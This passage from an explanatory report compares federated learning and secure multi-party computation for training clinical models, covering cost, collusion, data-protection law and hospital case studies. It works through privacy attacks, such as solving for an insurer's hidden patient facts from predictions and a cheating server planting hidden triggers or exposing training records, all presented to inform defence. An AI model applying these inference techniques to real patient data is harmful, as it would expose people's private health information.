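van Egmond and colleagues chose a method that can reduce this dependence. Their hospital, Erasmus MC, had data on exercise, smoking and drinking, and the insurer, Achmea, had claims, although they tested the protocol on synthetic records. They used Lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful facts to exactly zero, so the institutions need fewer facts for each prediction. If all the remaining facts happen to be at the hospital, it no longer needs the insurer.

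The embeddings can also leak information. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, describes an attack that recovers yes-or-no facts from them when an institution's part of the model is a single fully connected layer. MPC can hide the embeddings and release only the prediction, but the prediction alone may be enough to infer private information.

#### Solving for the other institution's data

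*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) assumes a perfectly secure protocol that gives one institution only the prediction. That institution also knows the model's weights, which it may need to explain its decisions.

Suppose the hospital's own facts and the bias contribute −0.5 to a patient's score. The insurer adds one fact, the number of specialist visits it paid for last year, with a weight of 0.3. The protocol returns a risk of 66.8 per cent. The hospital computes

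ln(0.668 / 0.332) ≈ 0.7

(0.7 + 0.5) / 0.3 = 4

and knows that the patient had four visits, just as one hospital could work out the other's infection count from their mean.

If the insurer also contributes the number of different medicines, with a weight of 0.2, the hospital has one equation and two unknowns. But both numbers must be whole, so only three combinations fit: four visits and no medicines, two visits and three medicines, or no visits and six medicines.

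A model that sorts patients into more classes reveals more. With c classes, the differences between the logarithms of the probabilities give c − 1 equations, so a model with five risk groups can reveal four of the insurer's facts at once if the equations are independent.

With a decision tree, the hospital can instead follow the branches that test its own facts and discard every path that ends in a prediction other than the one it received. If only one path remains, and it passes through "more than five specialist visits", the hospital learns that this is true of the patient. For neural networks and random forests, Luo and colleagues collect many predictions and train a generator to estimate the insurer's facts from the hospital's. Their attacks work best when there are many classes or when the two institutions' facts are closely related.

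#### Giving away less in each answer

The institutions could keep the weights in secret shares so that the hospital cannot write down the equation. But the hospital could still query the model about the same patient several times, changing its own entries each time. For a logistic regression, this reveals the weights of the hospital's facts. The hospital can subtract their contribution from the score, which leaves the insurer's part plus a constant. If the insurer contributes only one fact, the hospital can rank all its patients by that fact. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes a related attack on more complex models, in which the attacker queries the system freely and uses outside data to train a substitute for the other institution's part.

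Returning a class instead of a probability helps more. If the hospital in the example learned only that the risk was above 50 per cent, it would know that 0.3 times the number of visits exceeds 0.5, so the patient had at least two visits but could have had twenty.

Doctors may need more detail than that. PRIVEE alters the probabilities before releasing them, by amounts that depend on their ranking. If a system draws fresh noise for every request, the hospital can repeat the request and average out the noise. The PRIVEE paper includes simulations of this attack. The institutions can block it by storing the first altered answer for each patient and returning it every time, as long as the hospital cannot get a new answer by trivially changing its own data.

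## What stronger protection costs, and whom it requires you to trust

A private prediction processes one patient's data once. Training processes every patient's data many times and also computes gradients, so the choice between federated learning and MPC affects the amount of computation and communication far more for training than for prediction.

A model with 10 million weights, at 4 bytes each, takes up 40 MB. In each round of federated learning, every hospital downloads 40 MB and uploads 40 MB, so 100 rounds come to 8 GB per hospital, or 24 GB for all three. On a 200 Mbps connection, each hospital would spend about five minutes on these transfers. A hospital with 100,000 patients sends the same 40 MB per round as one with 100.

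Local computation and waiting can take much longer than the transfers. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease* (2026), federated averaging of a neural network spent 9.87 hours on local training, while training on pooled data took 7 seconds. The Stockholm site needed 142 seconds per round and the other sites about 35, so they spent most of each round waiting. Variants with extra privacy protection took about seven hours longer than federated averaging. Rounds of federated learning are not always slow, however. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports less than a third of a second per site per round on a platform for hospitals.

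Encrypting the updates slows training moderately. With eight clients and a model of about 600,000 weights, *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reported 12.3 seconds per training step with encryption and 2.1 without. Heavily compressing the updates cut the encrypted time to 2.9 seconds but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Training entirely under MPC

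Training small clinical models under MPC is already practical. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) trained a network on cell measurements using three dedicated servers. Twenty passes over the data took about 20 minutes on a 5 Gbps network and 45 minutes at 1 Gbps. On a related task, estimating the proportion of leukaemia cells in a sample, the average error was 1.0 percentage points under MPC, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training.

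Earlier MPC systems mostly trained image classifiers, and *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports that no known work had trained even ResNet-18 entirely under MPC. The largest models in the recent work appear to be language models of about 350 million weights, which researchers fine-tune rather than train from scratch. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports timings for full fine-tuning of one of them, RoBERTa-large, as a baseline for a method that uses fewer resources because it learns only a prompt, a short list of numbers placed before each text. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA matrices in the last eight of the model's 24 blocks. The data owner ran the first 16 blocks on its own computer, since their weights are public.

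Two parties did the computing in every run in the table, and Xie and colleagues also used a dealer. Each run had only 32 training texts.

| Source | Weights trained | Texts | Connection | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecP-Tuning* | All | Film-review sentences | 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 65.9 h | 67.4 TB |
| *SecP-Tuning* | Prompt only | Film-review sentences | 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 8.8 h | 14.2 TB |
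| Xie and colleagues | LoRA matrices | Film-review sentences | 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 2.5 h | 3.9 TB |
| Xie and colleagues | LoRA matrices | Film-review sentences | 200 Mbps, 40 ms | 27.7 h | 3.9 TB |
| Xie and colleagues | LoRA matrices | Reviews of about 100 tokens | 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 11.8 h | 20.5 TB |

The LoRA matrices contain about 131,000 weights, or roughly half a megabyte. A FedSGD client that exchanged them with a server in each of the 150 training steps would transfer about 160 MB in total. The MPC run sent about 25,000 times as much, not counting the dealer's preparation, which adds about another quarter. In return, the data owner never saw the matrices, and the model owner never saw the texts or any update computed from them.

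The ratio is smaller when all the weights change. A federated client would exchange about 2.8 GB per round for all of RoBERTa-large, while one MPC step on 512-token texts took about ten minutes and about 970 GB of communication. But a federated client can take many local steps per round, which reduces its communication per step, and MPC has no equivalent saving.

### Why the gap is so wide

In federated learning, a hospital does nearly all its arithmetic locally and sends one message per round. Under MPC, the parties exchange messages for almost every operation on every record. Multiplying by public weights is an exception, which is why matrix products accounted for only 9 per cent of the traffic when Xie and colleagues built a training step from standard MPC operations. Nearly all the rest came from functions that are not simple sums and products. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, still accounted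 for 15.3 of the 25.9 GB per step in their improved version. Softmax compares each token with every other, so its traffic grows with the square of the text's length and would be far higher for a discharge summary than for a film review.

Training also needs the derivative of each function and a rule for updating the weights. These steps accounted for 73 per cent of the traffic in SecP-Tuning's baseline. Xie and colleagues reduced the gradient computation to about a seventh of the forward pass by saving and reusing intermediate values, which stayed in shares.

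Fixed-point arithmetic can cause errors when each party divides its own share, as when three hospitals each divided their share of 20 by 10 and got the wrong answer. Dividing shares this way needs no messages, and with two parties and a modulus of 2⁶⁴ it nearly always works, because the hidden numbers are tiny compared with the modulus. Xie and colleagues put the chance of failure at about |x|/2³¹ for a product x, but a failure shifts the result by about four billion. One training step performs millions of these divisions. About 10 per cent of steps failed on sentences averaging 17 tokens, and half failed on reviews averaging 100 tokens.

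Exact division would avoid the failures but require extra messages for every multiplication. Xie and colleagues instead have the protocol check for impossibly large gradients and multiply the update by a hidden value, which is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise. A failed step then leaves the model unchanged, and neither party learns that it failed. On one task, accuracy was 65.7 per cent with this check and 52.7 per cent, close to chance, without it.

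Distance also slows training, though how much depends on the model. One of these steps needs 1,208 rounds of messages before the weights change, which adds about a second of waiting on a local network and 48 seconds at a delay of 40 milliseconds. The whole step took 664 seconds on the slower connection, so limited bandwidth accounted for most of the time. For a small model, delay can matter more than bandwidth. If the readmission model needed ten rounds per step and 10,000 steps, the waiting would grow from 80 seconds on the local network to over an hour at the 40-millisecond delay, even though the hospitals would send very little data.

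### Mixing the two methods

With secure aggregation, every client can still read the model, and some designs use more MPC to prevent this. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) secret-shares the trainable weights and each batch of data between a client and the server, which train the model together. The tests covered models of up to 355 million weights, but only the top layers were trained. With BERT-large, a batch of 32 texts took 0.73 seconds and 60 MB on a fast local network, or 1.9 seconds and 327 MB with more careful rounding. This may be enough for a hospital that wants to adapt a public model to one classification task.

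In *FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025), clients train in pairs. Each client keeps one secret share of its data and gives the other to its partner, and the pair trains a secret-shared copy of the model. Two servers then average the shares from all the pairs. Because the pairs work in parallel, training was up to 13 times as fast as in an earlier design where the server had to train with each client. The tests used handwritten digits and ran on a single four-core machine, so they are weak evidence of how fast training would be between hospitals in different cities.

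The pairing also depends on a server that everyone trusts to carry the messages and keep partners from learning each other's identities. That might work among thousands of clients, but with three hospitals, one would have no partner, and the other two could easily guess whom they were working with.

Some mixtures save work by showing intermediate results to the data owner. Xie and colleagues tested how well the data owner could use these to copy the secret LoRA matrices. A copy built from the internal representations of one batch of 32 texts agreed with the original on 99.2 per cent of test inputs. Using class scores alone gave about 94 per cent, but this is weaker evidence of leakage, because a model that the data owner trained alone on the easier tasks already agreed on up to 92.2 per cent. On the hardest task, the copies agreed on at least 82.9 per cent, compared with at most 72.4 per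 cent for the independent model.

### What colluding parties recover

If enough MPC servers collude, they can recover every input exactly, whereas federated learning never directly gives the other parties anyone's exact inputs. The table shows what an attacker would need to expose the data of hospital A's patients in a federation of three.

| Arrangement | Who can expose A's data | What they obtain |
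|---|---|---|
| Plain federated learning | The server alone | A's update in every round |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | The server with B and C | A's update in every round |
| MPC on three outside servers, honest majority | Any two servers | Every record, exactly |
| MPC run by the hospitals, honest majority | B and C | Every record, exactly |
| MPC run by the hospitals, dishonest majority | B or C with the dealer, if there is one | Potentially every record |

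Two colluding servers that hold Shamir shares can combine them to read the records, without any attack or knowledge of the model. Someone who holds A's updates still has to infer the records from them. That may be easy, as with a small batch and a fully connected first layer, or nearly impossible, as with a single logistic-regression gradient over 300 patients. A can also add enough noise to its updates to guarantee differential privacy, even if everyone else colludes.

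This is the best argument that federated learning can be safer than MPC. It is strongest when the hospitals would otherwise send their shares to outside servers, as in the cell-data project, where the data owners did not have to stay online during training. It fails if each hospital runs one of the computing parties under a dishonest-majority protocol and the parties generate their triples without a dealer. Even if B and C colluded, they would then learn only what the agreed output reveals, as long as the cryptography holds and everyone follows the protocol.

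The argument also doesn't account for how likely each failure is. A plain federated server receives A's updates in normal operation, whereas the operators of the two MPC servers would have to collude to expose A's data. The hospitals are choosing between a certain partial exposure and a total one that may never happen, and the second is preferable only if the servers are independent.

### Who runs the servers

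Three servers under one administrator protect data no better than one server, whatever the protocol's threshold. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) doubt that companies can do much better. A company that runs all the servers must isolate them from each other, which the paper calls "rarely realistic", and using outside servers adds engineering work and operational risk. Hospitals are better placed because they are already separate institutions with their own computer departments, but they lose this advantage if all three hire the same supplier to manage the system.

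A contract can forbid the operators from combining shares and set a penalty for doing so. An auditor can check that different people hold the passwords, that access logs exist and that the operators delete old shares. These checks can make collusion harder, but they don't prove that it never happened, because two administrators can compare copies of their shares without changing any of the protocol's messages.

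A hospital can check more for itself in federated learning than in MPC, because it can run today's published attacks on its own updates before sending them. An MPC share looks random regardless of how the recipients intend to use it, so the hospital would learn nothing from a similar test.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard than it seems, even against a server acting alone. Protocols for honest-but-curious parties often let a cheating server add an error of its choice to a product without knowing the product. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such errors to attack training. If the server adds 10,000 to the hidden prediction for a patient with the record (64, 1, 2.3), the gradient becomes about 10,000 times the record. If this happens in the last training step, the update is much larger than the old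 weights, and anyone who sees the finished model can divide its weights by its bias to recover the record.

That attack ruins the model, so the hospitals would notice, but smaller errors are harder to spot. In one test on records of Texas hospital stays, the cheating server increased the share of training patients that membership inference could identify from 3 to 76 per cent, at a setting that wrongly flagged one in a thousand patients outside the training data. Other attacks planted a hidden trigger that changed the model's answer almost every time, while average accuracy fell by no more than 2.3 points. Jagielski and colleagues simulated the protocols rather than running them, but they gave the attacker only errors that such protocols permit.

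Checks such as those in SPDZ prevent these attacks but require more computation and communication. The language-model systems and the paired design above all assume honest-but-curious parties, so their overhead reflects only that weaker guarantee. Hospitals that want protection against a cheating server should expect more overhead.

### Wrong data that nobody can see

Neither method ensures that a hospital's data are correct. Suppose C exports creatinine in micromoles per litre while A and B use milligrams per decilitre, so a patient's 2.3 appears as 203. An analyst with a pooled database would notice at once. In plain federated learning, the server's operator might notice that C's updates look strange. Under secure aggregation, the operator would see only a strange total, and under MPC the first sign might be a bad model. The same protections can also conceal deliberate tampering by a malicious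 hospital.

If the server sees individual updates, it can replace the average with a median. For updates of 5, 8 and 500, the average is 171 and the median is 8. *SecureAFL* (2026) combines a rule of this kind with a limit on the size of each update. Letting the server see individual updates reduces the hospitals' privacy, and the median sometimes makes the model worse, because it also discards the contribution of an honest hospital whose patients really are different.

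A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret, so hospitals can prove that their updates are within limits while keeping them hidden. In Ma and colleagues' system, each client proves that the individual entries and the overall size of its update are within limits. The server leaves out clients whose proofs fail and completes the sum, whereas some earlier systems had to abandon the round.

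Making the proofs takes most of the client's computing time. Ma and colleagues' design adds proofs to the usual limit checks, and these take 0.49 seconds for about 1,000 weights and 7 seconds for about 16,000. At that rate, these proofs alone would take over an hour per round for the model with 10 million weights, and the system is intended only for small models. The proofs also don't stop a client from sending a false value within the limit. If the limit is 10, C can send 10 instead of its true 2, which raises the total from 15 to 23.

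Checking updates can also complicate protection against the server. Ma and colleagues prove privacy only against an honest-but-curious server. They argue that a common way of proving security against a malicious server fails when clients must also prove how they computed their masks, though a different security proof might still work.

A more ambitious proof covers the training itself. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs that someone correctly fine-tuned a language model with billions of weights. C could produce a valid proof of this kind even if its creatinine values were in the wrong units, because the computation would still be correct.

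The server can also judge the combined model instead of the updates. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients report how well the current model fits their own data. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the previous round's participants, then picks the clients with the best reputations for the next round. This works with secure aggregation and adds little overhead, but clients can lie in their reports. It also suits large federations better than small ones. If all three hospitals take part every time, the server cannot tell whose update caused the harm. If it leaves one out to see what changes, the difference between the two sums may expose that hospital's update.

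MPC gives a dishonest hospital less freedom in one respect. A federated client can send an update of 500 regardless of what its records contain, whereas a hospital in MPC training supplies only records, and the protocol computes the gradient. The hospitals can also check the records while they are still secret-shared. Checking that a value lies between two limits takes two comparisons, so 10,000 patients with 64 values each would need 1.28 million comparisons. That is little work compared with training, because the check runs only once, while a layer of a thousand ReLUs needs 10 million comparisons in every pass over the same patients. The protocol could reveal only which hospital failed, and C would learn of its mistake before training began.

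If C records readmitted patients as never having returned, a range check won't detect this, because 0 is as valid an outcome as 1. Someone has to compare a sample of C's records with the patients' charts, and must be allowed to read both.

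## How data protection law treats updates and secret shares

Hospitals need a legal basis for reading each other's charts, and they may also need one for exchanging updates or secret shares. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not restrict whom a hospital sends an anonymous update to, but if the update is personal data about health, the hospital needs both a legal basis and one of a short list of exemptions. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and fewer fall on a processor, such as a cloud company, that handles data on the controller's behalf.

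### The Swedish readmission model

In 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, planned nearly the same project as our three hospitals. They wanted to train a federated model to predict which heart failure patients would return within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, picked the project for its first regulatory sandbox and gave the participants legal guidance in workshops. It published its conclusions in March 2023 in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare*.

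Each provider would train on facts such as sex, age and length of stay, and exchange weights with the others through a central server. According to the slides for IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), the project used no real personal data.

IMY and the participants settled on three questions. The easiest was whether each provider could train on its own patients' data. IMY thought it probably could, because Swedish law lets providers use patient data to develop the quality of care. The preparatory works for the health care law date from the mid-1990s and describe quality work without AI, but IMY and the National Board of Health and Welfare both favoured an interpretation that keeps up with technology.

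The second question was whether the providers would disclose patient data to each other by exchanging models. IMY considered two attacks, membership inference and model inversion. Membership alone would be sensitive here, since everyone in the training data had heart failure. An attacker would need only the shared model and its own training data, and each provider would have both. The providers estimated that an attack would also take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY concluded that it could not rule out disclosure. In its English summary, IMY stated more firmly that the providers "would be disclosing personal data".

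The technical basis for this conclusion is weak. IMY gives no success rate for either attack, and its account of model inversion is doubtful. In that account, the attacker adjusts an invented patient's details until the predicted risk approaches 100 per cent, then concludes that such a patient was probably in the training data. But a good readmission model should predict a high risk for any very ill patient, including patients who were not in the training data. Membership inference is the more serious concern, because a few unusual patients are highly exposed to it.

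Both attacks use the shared model rather than the updates on their way to the server. Secure aggregation would therefore not have removed IMY's objection, nor would MPC if both providers received the final weights. With only two providers, secure aggregation would not even have hidden one provider's update from the other.

The third question was whether the law allowed such a disclosure. IMY doubted that the rule on quality work covered it, because that rule concerns a provider's own operations. Swedish public authorities must give each other information on request unless it is secret, and patient data generally are. IMY did not prohibit the project, but because it did not examine whether any exception to secrecy applied, the providers still had no clear legal route.

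IMY stressed that its conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning. It left several questions open, including who was the controller for the central server, whether one provider could lawfully process data from the other, and how to inform patients. It suggested simpler models, less training and differential privacy as possible remedies, but did not assess any of them.

### What became of the project

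The partners then studied how to measure leakage in a project called LeakPro, which AI Sweden's *When will AI model reveal your sensitive data* describes as the pilot's natural successor. LeakPro's project manager, Johan Östman, argued that IMY's findings limit healthcare's ability to use AI, and that the same problem arises whenever an organisation shares a model trained on sensitive data. Both healthcare providers took part in LeakPro, and AI Sweden's *LeakPro* lists IMY as a member of the project's legal reference group.

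The project produced open-source software for measuring leakage from models, synthetic data and federated learning, according to *LEAKPRO*, a summary by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that helped fund the work. A second phase, AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2*, runs until November 2027. It again includes both providers, along with Scaleout, the company whose researchers co-wrote the paper arguing that gradient matching rarely works on modern image networks.

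Work on predicting readmissions also continued separately. Halmstad University's *AI model identifies heart failure patients at risk* (2025) describes a model that grew out of an earlier collaboration with Region Halland and is based on data from about 6,000 patients. Staff responded well to a prototype in small tests, but no hospital has put it into clinical use.

Other Swedish researchers tried to answer IMY's objections with additional protection. In *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, Brännvall, Linge and Östman tested differential privacy and homomorphic encryption on standard models. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), written for another sandbox, warns that the hidden partial results in secure aggregation may themselves count as encrypted personal data. The proposed project would seek guidance on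 this and use only synthetic data in the technical work.

Vinnova's *System demo, Analysis, Resource efficiency, Data sharing, Privacy, Beneficial* reports a more favourable result. A project led by the research institute RISE found decentralised processing technically feasible and helpful for meeting the privacy requirements of the European Health Data Space, the EU's framework for sharing and reusing health data. The results of such processing are not necessarily anonymous, however.

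AI Sweden's *Från fritext till patientsäkerhet* (2026), a report on using AI to analyse healthcare incident reports, recommends testing fine-tuned models for leakage with LeakPro. It calls this a precondition for possibly sharing the models between Swedish regions.

### What European authorities say about updates and models

In their 2025 briefing on federated learning, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection authority warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. The controller has to assess whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the participants exchange, and should do so when designing the system. The authorities expect that reconstructing training data will be difficult and often impossible, and will recover only a fraction of the data. But if it is possible, the controller needs safeguards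 and should inform people of the risk.

The two authorities also see legal advantages in keeping records local, beyond data minimisation and smaller losses in a breach. Keeping records local can count in a project's favour when a hospital assesses whether the project is proportionate. These advantages apply even if the updates are personal data, so a hospital does not have to prove anonymity to benefit.

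The finished model needs its own assessment. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, issued at the Irish authority's request. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant: that someone could extract training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment covers all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

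To meet this standard, a hospital needs evidence, such as the results of attacks on the model or a differential privacy guarantee. Pointing out that a model consists of weights is not enough. A Danish legal memo, Statens It's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataansvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), concluded that courts would most likely find personal data in the models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those are large language models, however, and a readmission model with a few dozen weights would present a much smaller risk.

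IMY has continued to treat models this way. Its *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026) examines who is responsible when a supplier fine-tunes an AI application for a customer. It refers to Opinion 28/2024 for models trained on personal data, according to datenrecht.ch's *Schwedische Datenschutzbehörde*.

### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte did not have the key that let the SRB match the codes to names. The Court held that whether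 coded data are personal for a recipient depends on whether the recipient could identify people by means it is reasonably likely to use.

This did not help the SRB with its duty to tell people who would receive their data. The Court assessed that duty from the SRB's perspective at the time of collection, when the comments were clearly personal data. A hospital may be in the same position. If an update is personal data for the hospital, the hospital should tell patients that the server's operator will receive it, even if the operator could not identify anyone.

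The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) build on this ruling. The Board adopted them for public consultation on 7 July 2026, so the final wording may differ. Under the draft, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero. A method of identification may not count if it is impossible, illegal, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. A contractual ban is weaker than a legal ban because the parties can change or ignore it. Even a legal ban may not be enough if there is concrete evidence that someone is likely to break it.

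Under the draft, data count as anonymous if they contain no unique combination of facts about one person, nobody can link a record to the same person's data elsewhere, and nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person. Data that fail any of these criteria need further analysis.

The inference criterion matters most for models. The Board suggests checking whether an inference about someone works equally well without their records. If it does, the inference reflects a general pattern rather than that person's data. A model therefore does not become personal data when an insurer applies the link between creatinine and readmission to a new customer. Differential privacy limits how much difference one person's records can make, but the Board's explanation of the test does not say how small ε must be.

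An attack that succeeds against only one person can defeat anonymity, so a low average success rate does not show that data is anonymous. But the attacker must have enough confidence in the result. In one of the Board's examples, someone infers many employees' salaries but gets only one right, and cannot tell which. The Board does not count this as identification. An attack on patient tables is therefore a greater legal risk if it can distinguish true records from false ones.

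The draft could change the outcome of the Swedish case. IMY found that an attack was possible, but the newer test is whether its likelihood is significant. The providers could argue that, as public authorities bound by law, neither would mount an unlawful attack on the other's patients, and that nobody had shown how often an attack would succeed.

Other parts of the draft would weaken the providers' case. The providers had said that an attacker would need intent, among other things, but the Board cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and may change. A couple of weeks' work hardly seems disproportionate, and the Board expects AI agents to reduce the effort further. The providers would also have to consider anyone else who might obtain the model, including dishonest employees and criminals. A test on the actual model would probably influence the answer more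 than these general arguments.

### A server with one share and a server with updates

Two paragraphs of the draft are especially relevant to the choice between federated learning and MPC, although neither mentions updates or secret shares. Under paragraph 15, when an organisation processes data on a controller's behalf, whether the data are personal for that organisation depends on the controller's perspective, so that controllers cannot escape the GDPR by outsourcing. Under paragraph 20, people can be identifiable even if different parties hold the information or decryption methods needed to identify them, as long as the parties are reasonably likely to combine them.

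The table applies these rules to a server outside the hospitals. It is an interpretation, not a position that the Board has taken.

| What the server holds | If it works on the hospitals' behalf | If its operator sets its own purposes |
|---|---|---|
| One secret share of each record | Personal data, because the hospital knows whose record it is | Probably anonymous, if the operator has no realistic way to get enough other shares |
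| Each hospital's update | Personal data, if the hospital could connect it to a patient | Personal data, if the operator could realistically extract information about a patient |
| Only the sum of the updates | The same test, applied to the sum | The same test, applied to the sum |

The first row holds even though a single share reveals nothing. A company that runs an MPC server for hospitals would normally be a processor, so under paragraph 15 the hospital's knowledge is decisive. The company would need a data processing contract, appropriate security and a procedure for reporting breaches. Secret sharing greatly reduces the harm from a breach at one server, but it does not exempt the server's operator from the GDPR.

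If the operator is independent, the collusion threshold matters legally as well as technically. With Shamir shares and a threshold of two, the hospitals have to consider how likely any two operators are to combine their shares. A contract that forbids this helps only as a supplement to technical measures. If the same supplier manages all three servers, it can already reconstruct the records, and the shares are personal data in its hands. The Board also wants controllers to consider foreseeable technology and whether anyone could break the encryption. If an eavesdropper recorded shares on their way to the servers and the channels' encryption later failed, those shares could therefore become personal data in the eavesdropper's hands.

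Hospitals that run the computing servers themselves are unlikely to count as independent recipients. If A, B and C jointly decide to train a readmission model and choose the method, they are probably joint controllers. The draft cites an earlier ruling that an organisation can be a joint controller of personal data without access to them. B could therefore share responsibility for A's patients' data even if it sees only random numbers.

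Whether updates are personal data depends on the model, the batch size and the number of updates. An update computed on a small batch by a model with a fully connected first layer is hard to call anonymous. A single logistic-regression gradient over 300 patients is much more likely to be anonymous, but fifty such gradients from the same patients need to be assessed together. Secure aggregation leaves less to assess on the server's side, but an update that was personal data before the hospital masked it remains personal data for the hospital.

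### Sending shares abroad

The Board has explicitly accepted MPC as a safeguard for transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area whose authorities may have excessive access to the data. Under its Recommendations 01/2020 (final version, June 2021), an exporter can split the data so that no single part reveals anything about a person, and send each part to a processor in a different jurisdiction. The processors may then compute on the parts together using MPC.

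Under the Board's conditions, the protocol must be secure against malicious parties, and there must be no evidence that the countries' authorities work together in a way that would let them combine the parts. The exporter must also check that the authorities could not use information they already have to link a part to a person. Three servers in the same country would fail these conditions, as would most of the faster MPC systems for language models, which assume honest-but-curious parties. The split data remain subject to the transfer rules, and MPC is a way to comply with them.

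The recommendations contain no equivalent example for model updates. A European hospital that joins a federation with an American server therefore has to assess its updates under the general rules. If the updates are personal data, sending them to the server is a transfer, even though the records stay at the hospital.

### The American approach

In the United States, the main health privacy rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). They cover most healthcare providers and health insurers, and the contractors ("business associates") that handle identifiable health information for them. An organisation can take data outside the rules by de-identifying them in one of two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, provided it does not actually know that someone could identify a person from what remains. Or it can have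 a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small and document the reasons.

Neither method was designed for gradients. An update may fail the first method even though it contains no field labelled "name" or "date of birth", because a hospital that has recovered a patient's record from its own update could hardly claim not to know of the risk. The second method suits updates better, because the expert can run attacks on the actual model and consider who will receive it.

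HIPAA may treat a server that holds one secret share much as the European draft does. In its 2016 guidance on cloud computing, the US health department explained that a company storing encrypted patient information for a hospital is a business associate even if it has no decryption key. The guidance does not discuss secret sharing, but a company that stores one unreadable share for a hospital is in a very similar position, and the hospital would be prudent to sign a business associate agreement with it.

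## Choosing between them for clinical data

Hospitals have used both methods on real patient data, and researchers have tested combinations of the two on national datasets. These projects had different medical aims and protected different information.

### Forty-eight patients in Munich and Rome

LMU University Hospital in Munich and the Policlinico Gemelli in Rome each gave 24 patients MRI-guided radiotherapy for cancer that had spread to the adrenal glands. Surgeons usually remove such tumours, and few centres have the equipment for this radiotherapy, so neither hospital had enough patients to evaluate the treatment on its own data. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* (Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis of all 48 patients under MPC.

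The hospitals split their data into secret shares held by three servers, one for each hospital and a third run by LMU Munich. A researcher at the university sent commands to the servers and received only summaries of the pooled data. A frequency table took 0.38 seconds and a set of quantiles 0.96 seconds. These times are little guide to how long training a neural network would take, because the project only computed statistics. The survival analysis ran partly outside MPC. The servers counted patients by month of follow-up, and the researchers loaded the resulting tables into ordinary statistics software.

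The first joint computation took place fourteen months after the November 2022 proposal to use MPC. The documentation ran to 98 pages, and the data protection officers gave permission four days after it was complete. Ballhausen and colleagues believe that ordinary data sharing would have required most of the same steps. Expertise was also a problem, because the cryptographer who programmed the analysis for a 2019 trial with a Berlin hospital had since left for a government agency. For the new computation, the team licensed a commercial MPC system and gave each hospital a short script for uploading its data.

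A law firm advised the team to treat the method as pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation, so the data remained personal data and patients had to consent as they would for ordinary sharing. The ethics committee had approved sharing pseudonymised records between the partners, so MPC exposed less than the approval allowed. The study did not test whether MPC can make a project lawful when the hospitals have no permission to share data.

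The security guarantee assumes that the parties do not collude. However, the Munich hospital and the university are closely linked, and Ballhausen is affiliated with both. A hospital that wanted three independent operators would have chosen a different third party.

The results also reveal something about individuals. The paper gives 16 men and 8 women for Munich and 29 men and 19 women overall, so Rome treated 13 men and 11 women. Those counts are harmless, but some of the survival tables have cells containing a single patient. When asked about reconstructing people from aggregated data in heise's December 2025 interview *39C3*, Ballhausen said that MPC never merges the data. That answer is about input privacy, but a cell with one patient reveals the same thing whether it comes from MPC or from a pooled database.

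### What federated hospital projects protect

Federated projects have reached far more patients than secure multi-party computation projects. Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from 1,428 patients with anal cancer, a rare disease, at 14 centres in Europe and Australia (*An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*). They used Cox regression, which estimates how much each factor, such as tumour size, raises or lowers the rate of death or relapse.

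The researchers then tested the models on 277 patients at two more centres. The table gives the c-index, the proportion of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order (guessing would score 0.5).

| Outcome | Trained on 14 centres | Trained on one centre with 210 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| No relapse near the original tumour | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| No distant spread | 0.79 | 0.62 |

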